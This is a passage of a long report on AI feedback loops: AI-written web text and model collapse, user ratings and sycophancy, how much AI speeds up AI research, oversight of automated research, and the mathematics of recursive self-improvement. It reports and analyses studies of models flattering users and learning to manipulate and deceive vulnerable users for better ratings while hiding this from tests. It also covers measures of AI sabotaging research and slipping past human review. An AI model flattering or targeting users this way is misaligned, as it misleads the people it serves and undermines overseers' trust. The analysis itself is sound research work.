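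In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories, so the "real" data were also synthetic. The test therefore measured how well a small model imitates larger ones. This doesn't affect the comparison between replacing and accumulating data, but the experiment provides little evidence about the loss of rare human knowledge, because simple stories contain hardly any.

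Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe the web better, because old pages mostly remain available to developers. Their result removes the reason to think that models will inevitably degrade into producing nonsense. Models could still lose some quality or variety, and the size of this moderate loss would depend on how much AI text developers train on and what they filter out.

### How much of the web is AI-written

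Three recent studies measured how much text on the web is written with AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) took about 490,000 English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used pages as the Internet Archive first saved them.

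| Study | Pages | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, mid-2025 | about 35% |

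The two figures for English pages of all ages differ by a factor of three, although both teams used the same archive and the same main detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues counted any page with AI-generated or AI-edited text, while Bestvater and colleagues looked for significant signs of AI authorship, and this difference in definition probably explains much of the gap. Visokay and colleagues also corrected for the detector's mistakes. If a detector flags 21% of pages, catches 80% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the true share is

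$$\frac{0.21 - 0.02}{0.80 - 0.02} \approx 24\%$$

Their method is a more elaborate version of this, with error rates that vary by language and type of page. They checked for false alarms using pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text to find. Their interval of 22.9% to 24.4% accounts for uncertainty in the error rates but not for disagreement about what should count as AI text.

The figures for newer pages agree more closely, but Pew Research Center could find a publication date on only 10% to 15% of pages, and those are not a random sample. Both studies of Common Crawl show a rapid rise. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

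How much AI text a developer takes in depends on which pages it uses. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least connected websites, such as those of small businesses, but on only 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most connected ones and about 6% of pages from American government and university sites. The least connected 99% of websites accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in AI text. Companies rarely publish which pages they keep, but one that prefers well-connected sources takes in much less AI text than the headline figure suggests.

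Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI-written web pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and that samples from months with more AI text were less varied overall. They found no significant link between AI text and factual errors, although three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed there was one. The correlation across months can't show that AI text caused the loss of variety, since many things changed online between 2022 and 2025. The direct comparison of pages is better evidence, but people may use AI more for subjects that were already repetitive.

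Dolezal and colleagues wrote that the prevalence of AI text makes model collapse an "empirical concern". Their study measured text likely to end up in training data, but neither it nor the other two studies trained a model on such text. They also left open whether collapse occurs only when a model learns from the output of its own earlier versions, since the web contains text from many different models. The collapse experiments also did not account for people's tendency to select the better answers and edit them before publishing.

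A developer could test whether AI text on the web harms new models by training three models with the same recipe and number of tokens. The first would train on a 2026 crawl as it is. For the second, the developer would replace the pages that a detector flags as AI-written with human-written pages on similar subjects. For the third, it would replace the same number of randomly chosen pages in the same way, to measure the effect of replacement alone. If the first model did worse than both others, for example at recalling rare facts or writing varied text, AI text on the web would be the likely cause. Testing whether the damage builds up would require repeating the experiment over several generations, with each model writing a realistic share of the next crawl.

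### How approval becomes a training signal

User ratings are a more direct route back into training than web text, because developers collect them for that purpose. A common method begins with people comparing two answers to the same question. The developer trains a reward model to give each answer a score $r$, so that the scores reproduce the choices people made:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

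Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as its reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, since a model that pursues the score too hard may find answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model. In theory, the best compromise gives each answer $y$ a new probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability before this training and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

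This can greatly amplify a slight preference. Suppose a user has made a mistake and the model can either agree with the user or correct the mistake. Raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.20. Before training, the model agrees in 20% of such cases.

| Strength of the penalty, $\tau$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agreeable answers after training | 23% | 65% | 93% |

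Real training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum exactly, and developers also reward accuracy. But in the example, the model ends up flattering nearly everyone even though the raters are almost evenly split. Raters don't have to like flattery to reward it, because those who don't know which answer is right may find agreement more convincing.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy: a model adapts its answers to please the user even when this makes them wrong. The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. They found sycophancy in five leading chatbots of the time, which sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the user asked if they were sure. In a large set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both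 people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The chatbots tested are long out of date, but the findings about human preferences are less dated because people have changed less than the models.

Those comparisons came from people rating answers for a developer. An ordinary user who presses a thumbs-up button has a personal stake in the conversation and may be easier to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and treated the rest properly.

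Training on user approval would favour manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose manipulation raises approval by 50 points among the vulnerable 2% and lowers it by 10 points among the others. Manipulating everyone would lower average approval by 8.8 points, but manipulating only the vulnerable would raise it by one point. This targeting is also hard to detect, since a test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable user. Adding safety training or a second model to filter out bad answers helped in some of Williams and colleagues' settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

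This study trained real models with simulated users. It shows what behavior reinforcement learning can find when some users respond as the simulated ones did, but it doesn't measure how many real people would.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Users complained that the model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. The company explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

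According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, results on its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with it.

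This is the most direct public evidence that user approval can change a widely used model for the worse. It is weak evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no comparison that removed only the ratings. The trial is the most troubling part of the account, because the company tested for the same approval that the training had increased.

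The episode covers only one cycle of the feedback loop. Ratings of earlier versions influenced a new one, but OpenAI withdrew it before ratings of that version could be used to train a successor. Complaints were also feedback, and they counteracted the ratings.

### Sycophancy and human subjects

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of the studies in their sample asked people whether an answer seemed sycophantic to them. Researchers typically invented a user with stated views, asked the model "Are you sure?", put a misleading word or picture into the question, or had another language model judge the answers. The only study that used human raters had them judge general quality.

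These methods can mistake other behaviour for sycophancy. A model that drops a correct answer when questioned may just be unreliable, and a model that writes differently for a doctoral student may be adapting sensibly to its reader. Batzner and colleagues suggest the term "agreeableness bias" for results obtained without human judgements. Their review is short and its sample small, but their point about labels is fair. The label matters less for the feedback loop, which requires only that agreement earns higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues had already tested that on choices made by people.

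*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a later study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, did use human subjects. It reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Its two preregistered experiments had 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. This is experimental evidence that flattery increases approval, but the conversations were short, and people might tire of flattery over months.

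A company could test the whole feedback loop by randomly dividing consenting users between two initially identical versions of a chatbot. It would regularly retrain one on its own users' ratings and the other on everything except those ratings. After each round, independent judges would score both for accuracy and flattery without knowing which version they were reading. A gap in scores after the first round would confirm that ratings can cause sycophancy. If the gap kept widening as each version learned from the users it had influenced, the loop would be reinforcing itself. If the gap levelled off, the process would have settled, as the house prices did at 2.

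## How much AI speeds up AI research

Chatbots can influence their successors through web text and user ratings without doing any research. They can also do part of the work of building those successors, as Good envisioned in the 1960s when he wrote about machines that design better machines. AI companies publish many figures on this work, but they measure four different things: the share of code that AI writes, the output of each person, the productivity of whole projects, and the pace of AI progress. A large increase in one can accompany a small increase in the next.

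### Why the four quantities differ

Suppose a research project takes one person a 40-hour week, with 20 hours for writing code and 20 for everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI then makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 22 hours, so the researcher can finish 1.8 times as many. In general, if AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole speeds up by a factor of

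$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even if the coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

The figure of 1.8 holds only if the researcher spends the saved hours on the rest of the work. A researcher who keeps coding for 20 hours a week will write ten times as much code but finish no more projects. The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure of speed, because someone who takes as long to check the AI's code as to write it by hand saves no time.

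AI progress also depends on compute for experiments, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If the elasticity of research output with respect to staff effort is also one third, making staff 1.8 times as productive raises research output by a factor of $1.8^{1/3}$, or about 1.2.

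| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Up to 100% |
| Code per person | 1.8 to 10 times as much |
| Finished projects per person | 1 to 1.8 times as many |
| Pace of AI progress | 1 to 1.2 times as fast |

### Randomized trials with programmers

Early field experiments mostly measured output per person, in lines of code or submitted changes, and found increases of 14% to 51% with AI. But AI can raise these counts by writing longer code or by leading programmers to split one change into several.

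*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by fixing the tasks first. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, taking about two hours each, in open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developers could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

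The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The developers used tools from the first half of 2025, mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, found evidence for five, and warned that many of these were specific to the setting. The developers' beliefs about the effect differed from the trial's measurement by about 40 percentage points, which matters more today because most later figures rest on people's own estimates.

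METR, where Becker and colleagues work, started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Ten of the original group, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
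| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time. METR thinks both results probably underestimate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, the true saving is 26%. A trial that leaves out those two tasks would measure 10%.

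METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection bias worse. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same set tasks. Set tasks would stop developers from choosing their own tasks, but would make the work less realistic. In one early study that used a set task, AI users were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a job that probably appears many times in a model's training text.

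### What technical workers report

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Respondents estimated how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded.

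The answers differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a day, which is a large gain in speed, but might never have bothered to build it without AI. The gain in value is therefore more relevant to AI progress than the gain in speed, though harder to estimate.

Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is hard to reconcile with the trial of early 2025, although the people and the work were different. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. METR also examined the claims of seven people who reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results of the work in only two cases, and judged both claims exaggerated.

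Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. The survey is better evidence that AI is becoming more useful than of how useful it is, and even the evidence of an increase depends on respondents accurately remembering how useful AI was a year earlier.

### What the companies report

The first of the four quantities is the share of new code that AI writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each put this share at 75% or more. The second is output per person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

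Anthropic's staff have also estimated their own uplift at about four times, in a poll of 130 people on the company's chat system. The figure appeared in the system card (a technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Even if the fourfold estimate were right, research output would rise by a factor of about 1.6, not four, using the elasticity of one third from above.

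Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves it. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so an error in how Claude rates its own contribution would directly affect the result. The 26% is a share of work, not a measure of speed-up. If the tasks Claude led had made up 26% of staff time and now took no human time, research and development would be 1.35 times as fast overall. In practice, people still spend time supervising those tasks, though AI also saves time on others.

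Anthropic's claims about the last quantity, the pace of progress, are much more modest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In September it again found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. METR found in October that Anthropic's capability index was rising nearly twice as fast as before, but it did not credit AI with all of the change, so the two findings are compatible.

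Anthropic reports eight times the code, four times the productivity by its staff's estimate, and less than twice the pace. These figures are compatible. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic said one reason is that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, which the company called a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that does, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet by OpenAI's figures, its agents completed fewer than half of two-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

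OpenAI had also said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but without the starting figure outsiders can't tell whether it is now large. The increase shows that OpenAI's researchers use coding models far more than they did, but not how much more research they finish.

### From more code to better results

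At other companies, the gains from AI get lost to extra code review, bugs and failures. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and failures per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

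According to MIT Sloan's summary of Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Measuring only activity would therefore overstate the growth in output. Releases are a better measure of finished work, though counting them ignores how much each one improves the product.

AI research has a similar gap between carrying out a study and reaching a sound conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still,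 the agents failed to reach sound conclusions, a part of research that most company figures leave out.

Models do better in other tests. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem whose answer a program can score, but solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic has compared Claude with its own researchers at making research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. If that trend continues, judgement may become less of a constraint, but a single decision is much easier to compare than a whole line of research.

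### Fourteen proposed measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Many concern oversight, defined in the paper as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The paper's term "oversight gap" refers to the difference between the oversight that research needs and what it gets. AI could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more work, or widen it by producing more work than they can check.

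Eight of the measures require access to a company's staff, systems or accounts. Outsiders can test or roughly estimate the other six.

| Measure | Who can collect it | What it would reveal about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Outsiders too | Nothing directly |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Outsiders too | Whether human checking still improves the work |
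| Tests in which an AI is told to sabotage research | The company | Whether existing checks would catch it |
| Tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | Outsiders too | How much checking the AI needs |
| Fall in the compute needed for a given score | Outsiders, roughly | Nothing directly |
| Staff surveys about productivity | The company | Whether AI helps people to check work |
| AI's part in major decisions | The company | How closely people supervise it when the stakes are high |
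| How researchers spend their time | The company | Hours spent on checking |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | The company | How many errors escape review |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | The company | Whether the need for checking is growing |
| Number of researchers and their performance | Outsiders, roughly | How many people are available to check |
| Division of compute between activities | Outsiders, roughly | Nothing directly |
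| Compute's share of research spending | The company | Nothing directly |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | The company | Which actions nobody has to review |

The record of defects comes closest to measuring the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the AI's work needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company finds serious faults in 1% of AI-written code after release, and in 2% a year later, although people have reviewed the code just as carefully. That rise would mean the gap has grown. If the company had cut back on reviews in the meantime, the cut could explain the rise, so Chan and colleagues want companies to record how much review each piece of work received.

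On both this measure and the count of subversion attempts, a company that looks less carefully will find fewer problems. These are also among the measures that companies have most reason to keep private, because bad results could damage confidence in their products. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some sensitive measures, including subversion attempts and AI's part in major decisions, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outside auditors could check the figures, since a company that feared government intervention might understate how much it had automated.

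A measure of automation can also change very little just as the effects of automation become large. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research is ten times faster. At 99%, it is 100 times faster, if nothing else, such as compute, limits it. Chan and colleagues warn of this in general terms and add that most of their measures record automation only after it has happened.

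Bodkin and colleagues also object that nobody has said what value of these measures would be too high, and that none of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish shows whether staff understand the work they approve. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Under Anthropic's definition, Claude can lead a task even if the person who approves the result doesn't understand it.

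They propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. Work on any piece that nobody could explain would stop until someone could. Such an audit would need a company's cooperation, but one rough sign of declining attention is already public. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. Fewer comments could also mean better code, so counting them can't replace asking people what they understand.

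## When AI research by AI would accelerate itself

Even if we knew exactly how much AI speeds up research, we might not know whether that speed-up would lead to further speed-ups. People use "recursive self-improvement" for several situations, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four of them: a feedback loop, research that AI could do entirely, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion.

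Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades while people still did most of the work, so a feedback loop can run for a long time without full automation.

Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and a company can run twice as many AI researchers each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, the second takes two years and the third takes four, so progress slows down.

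If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7. This is self-sustaining acceleration, because progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. The times add up to 48 months, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite after four years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for cases like this, where capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

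Acceleration need not end in an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that when improvement comes in separate rounds, capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time each round takes (the generation time) shrinks towards zero fast enough. If no doubling in the example can take less than a month, efficiency after four years is about 4,000 times its starting value, and it doubles monthly from then on. Ord thinks some minimum generation time is very likely, since a better way to make chips takes decades to develop and a better pretraining method takes months.

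### Three steps round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues model the loop in three steps. Research effort $R$, which combines staff, AI researchers and compute for experiments, raises algorithmic efficiency $A$. Higher efficiency produces more capability $C$ from the same training compute. Higher capability then adds to research effort.

If the elasticity of each step is constant and outside inputs stay fixed, the steps are

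$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}, \qquad C = A^{\kappa}, \qquad R = C^{\rho}$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which efficiency rises. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Substituting the other two equations into the first and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = A^{\phi+\lambda\rho\kappa-1}$$

Growth speeds up as $A$ rises if the exponent is above zero. When $\phi$ is below 1, that condition is the same as

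$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\times\rho\times\kappa > 1$$

The product works like Fermi's $k$ for the uranium pile, the number that Yudkowsky could not measure for AI in 2013.

The fraction $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ is the return to research. If effort has to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling every year, the return is 1. If efficiency grows more slowly than effort, the return is below 1. $\rho$ is the percentage increase in research effort from a one per cent increase in capability, and it is the hardest to measure. $\kappa$ is the percentage increase in capability from a one per cent increase in efficiency.

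Cunningham and colleagues report that $\phi$ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where each further gain has taken more research effort. The forum post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* disputes how conclusive this evidence is. When a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with one that has more room for improvement, and studies of single products don't capture that switch. AI developers arguably made a similar switch when much of their progress moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

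### A threshold of 15% per point

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and define $C$ as $e^{\text{ECI}}$. Then $\rho$ is roughly the percentage by which one additional ECI point increases research effort.

For the return to research, they take an estimate that efficiency in pretraining has tripled every year. Staff at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also grown about threefold a year, so the return is $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$. For $\kappa$, they use the relation between compute and the index, 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for ten times the compute. This assumes that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in compute. The threshold for $\rho$ is therefore

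$$\frac{1}{1\times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calibration, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research effort by about 15%.

The estimate of the actual value starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when nobody had clear evidence of any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff are right that Claude makes them four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by $(\ln 4)/16$, or about 9%.

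The product of the three terms is then 0.56. An improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of 2.3%. A loop this strong would more than double the long-run growth that outside inputs produce, but progress would not accelerate without those inputs.

A company can progress quickly without being above the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derives a closely related condition. In its simplest model, more staff or compute speeds up progress without changing whether improvements amplify themselves, and a system just above the threshold may accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice. If Burtsev's version of the product is 1.2 and a new generation of models takes six months, a small extra gain doubles at most once every 23 months. METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index has been rising 1.9 times as fast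 as before therefore can't establish which side of the threshold the company is on.

### Other values in the same formula

Cunningham and colleagues stress that their inputs are very uncertain, but they don't publish results for other values. The table therefore shows this report's own calculations, which use the same formula with a higher rate of algorithmic progress and lower gains in research effort.

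| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Product if efficiency triples each year | Product if efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.6 times | 3% | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The tenfold rate is the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, and it covers all of training, not only pretraining. At that rate, with effort still growing threefold a year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point. The 9% gain is above that threshold, so acceleration would already be sustaining itself.

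That combination probably overstates the return. If efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold, because companies have begun to run large numbers of AI systems as researchers. If effort grew tenfold too, the return is back to 1 and the threshold to 15%.

The fourfold uplift also overstates the added research effort, because it covers only the work of staff. The last row uses a 1.6-fold gain, which assumes that staff account for a third of research effort. The poll behind the fourfold figure appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift and the 16 points don't quite correspond.

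An average since February 2025 has the opposite fault, because it may hide a recent rise. Suppose each of the first eight points added 1% to research effort and each of the last eight added 16%. The total gain would still be about fourfold and the average about 9%, but the latest models would be over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to have been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

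Spending offers a separate check on $\rho$. A company that spends its research budget well moves money between inputs until an extra dollar does equal good everywhere. In that case, the elasticity of research effort with respect to an input equals the input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues therefore write

$$\rho = \gamma S$$

where $S$ is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and $\gamma$ converts their quality into numbers. Estimates based on work from 2023 put $\gamma$ at 0.15 to 0.3, which makes one ECI point worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers.

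At the upper value, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At the lower value, even spending the whole budget would not quite be enough. The 9% figure would still require between 29% and 58% of the budget. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but it was surely much lower in early 2025, which is a reason to think that 9% is too high or that the old estimates of $\gamma$ no longer apply.

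### Full automation without new chips

These figures all describe research that people still direct. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen once AI could do all of it, with no new hardware. Each doubling of efficiency would then let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, as in the doubling examples above, so progress would accelerate as long as the return to research exceeded 1.

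Eth and Davidson found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, which puts the return above 1. They concluded that progress could plausibly accelerate, and that the first systems able to automate all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months.

Cunningham and colleagues' return of exactly 1 is borderline, so a fairly small error in either direction would reverse the answer. Eth and Davidson also measured research effort by the number of human researchers. If compute for experiments grew faster than staff, they underestimated the growth in effort and overestimated the return.

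The most serious objection to their scenario is that compute is scarce, so a million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

The effect depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose staff or AI labour $L$ accounts for a third of research effort and compute for experiments $E$ for two thirds. Two common formulas fit these shares equally well:

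$$R = L^{1/3}E^{2/3} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{3L}+\frac{2}{3E}}$$

With ten times the labour and the same compute, effort rises 2.2 times under the first formula and 1.4 times under the second. As labour increases further, effort grows without limit under the first formula but never exceeds 1.5 times its starting value under the second. Present spending doesn't show which formula is correct. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to find out in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

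Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They say better algorithms also reduce the months needed to train each new model. Past progress supports this argument, but it holds only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, more efficient training helps little. Ord also expects training times to reach a minimum eventually.

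Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that algorithmic gains are larger at larger scales raises a different problem. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case, in which $T$ is training compute:

$$C = \min(A,T)\times T$$

With $T$ at 10, raising $A$ from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising $A$ further, to 1,000, adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. In that case, an acceleration without new chips would stop almost at once.

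Developers have been enlarging their training runs for years, so they have looked for methods that work well at large scale and had little reason to look for others. A company or an AI short of compute would search for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested how quickly they would find them.

### Easy gains and easily checked tasks

AI agents doing research may also use up the easy discoveries quickly. METR asked agents to speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun. They found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns fell much more slowly, and each 1% gain in speed cost them an estimated $2,500 or so. The agents' result comes from a single run, and a stronger model might get further before levelling off.

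Amdahl's law can also stall a feedback loop. If training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by about half, and further improvements to that stage barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. During one, the measured product could exceed 1, which would look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration.

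AI will probably first improve the parts of AI research where a program can check the result. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that models trained on their own output improve where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, and get worse where they can't. In one study they describe, nine models revised their own drafts of literary translations. The revisions improved fluency and style much more than faithfulness to the original.

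Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones enter the acceleration condition. AI could keep getting better at optimising code while improving only slowly at running a hospital or judging a research direction. The index used in the calibration combines many benchmarks, so it could miss an acceleration confined to a few of them.

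Ord points out that a model could in principle reach an infinite time horizon by no longer failing at the routine computer work the metric covers, while still lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning.

An acceleration limited to easily checked tasks might spread to others, because AI that searches only for higher benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with every kind of task. Even if it didn't spread, it would be dangerous, because cyberattacks are among the easily checked tasks.

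### Loops through revenue and investment

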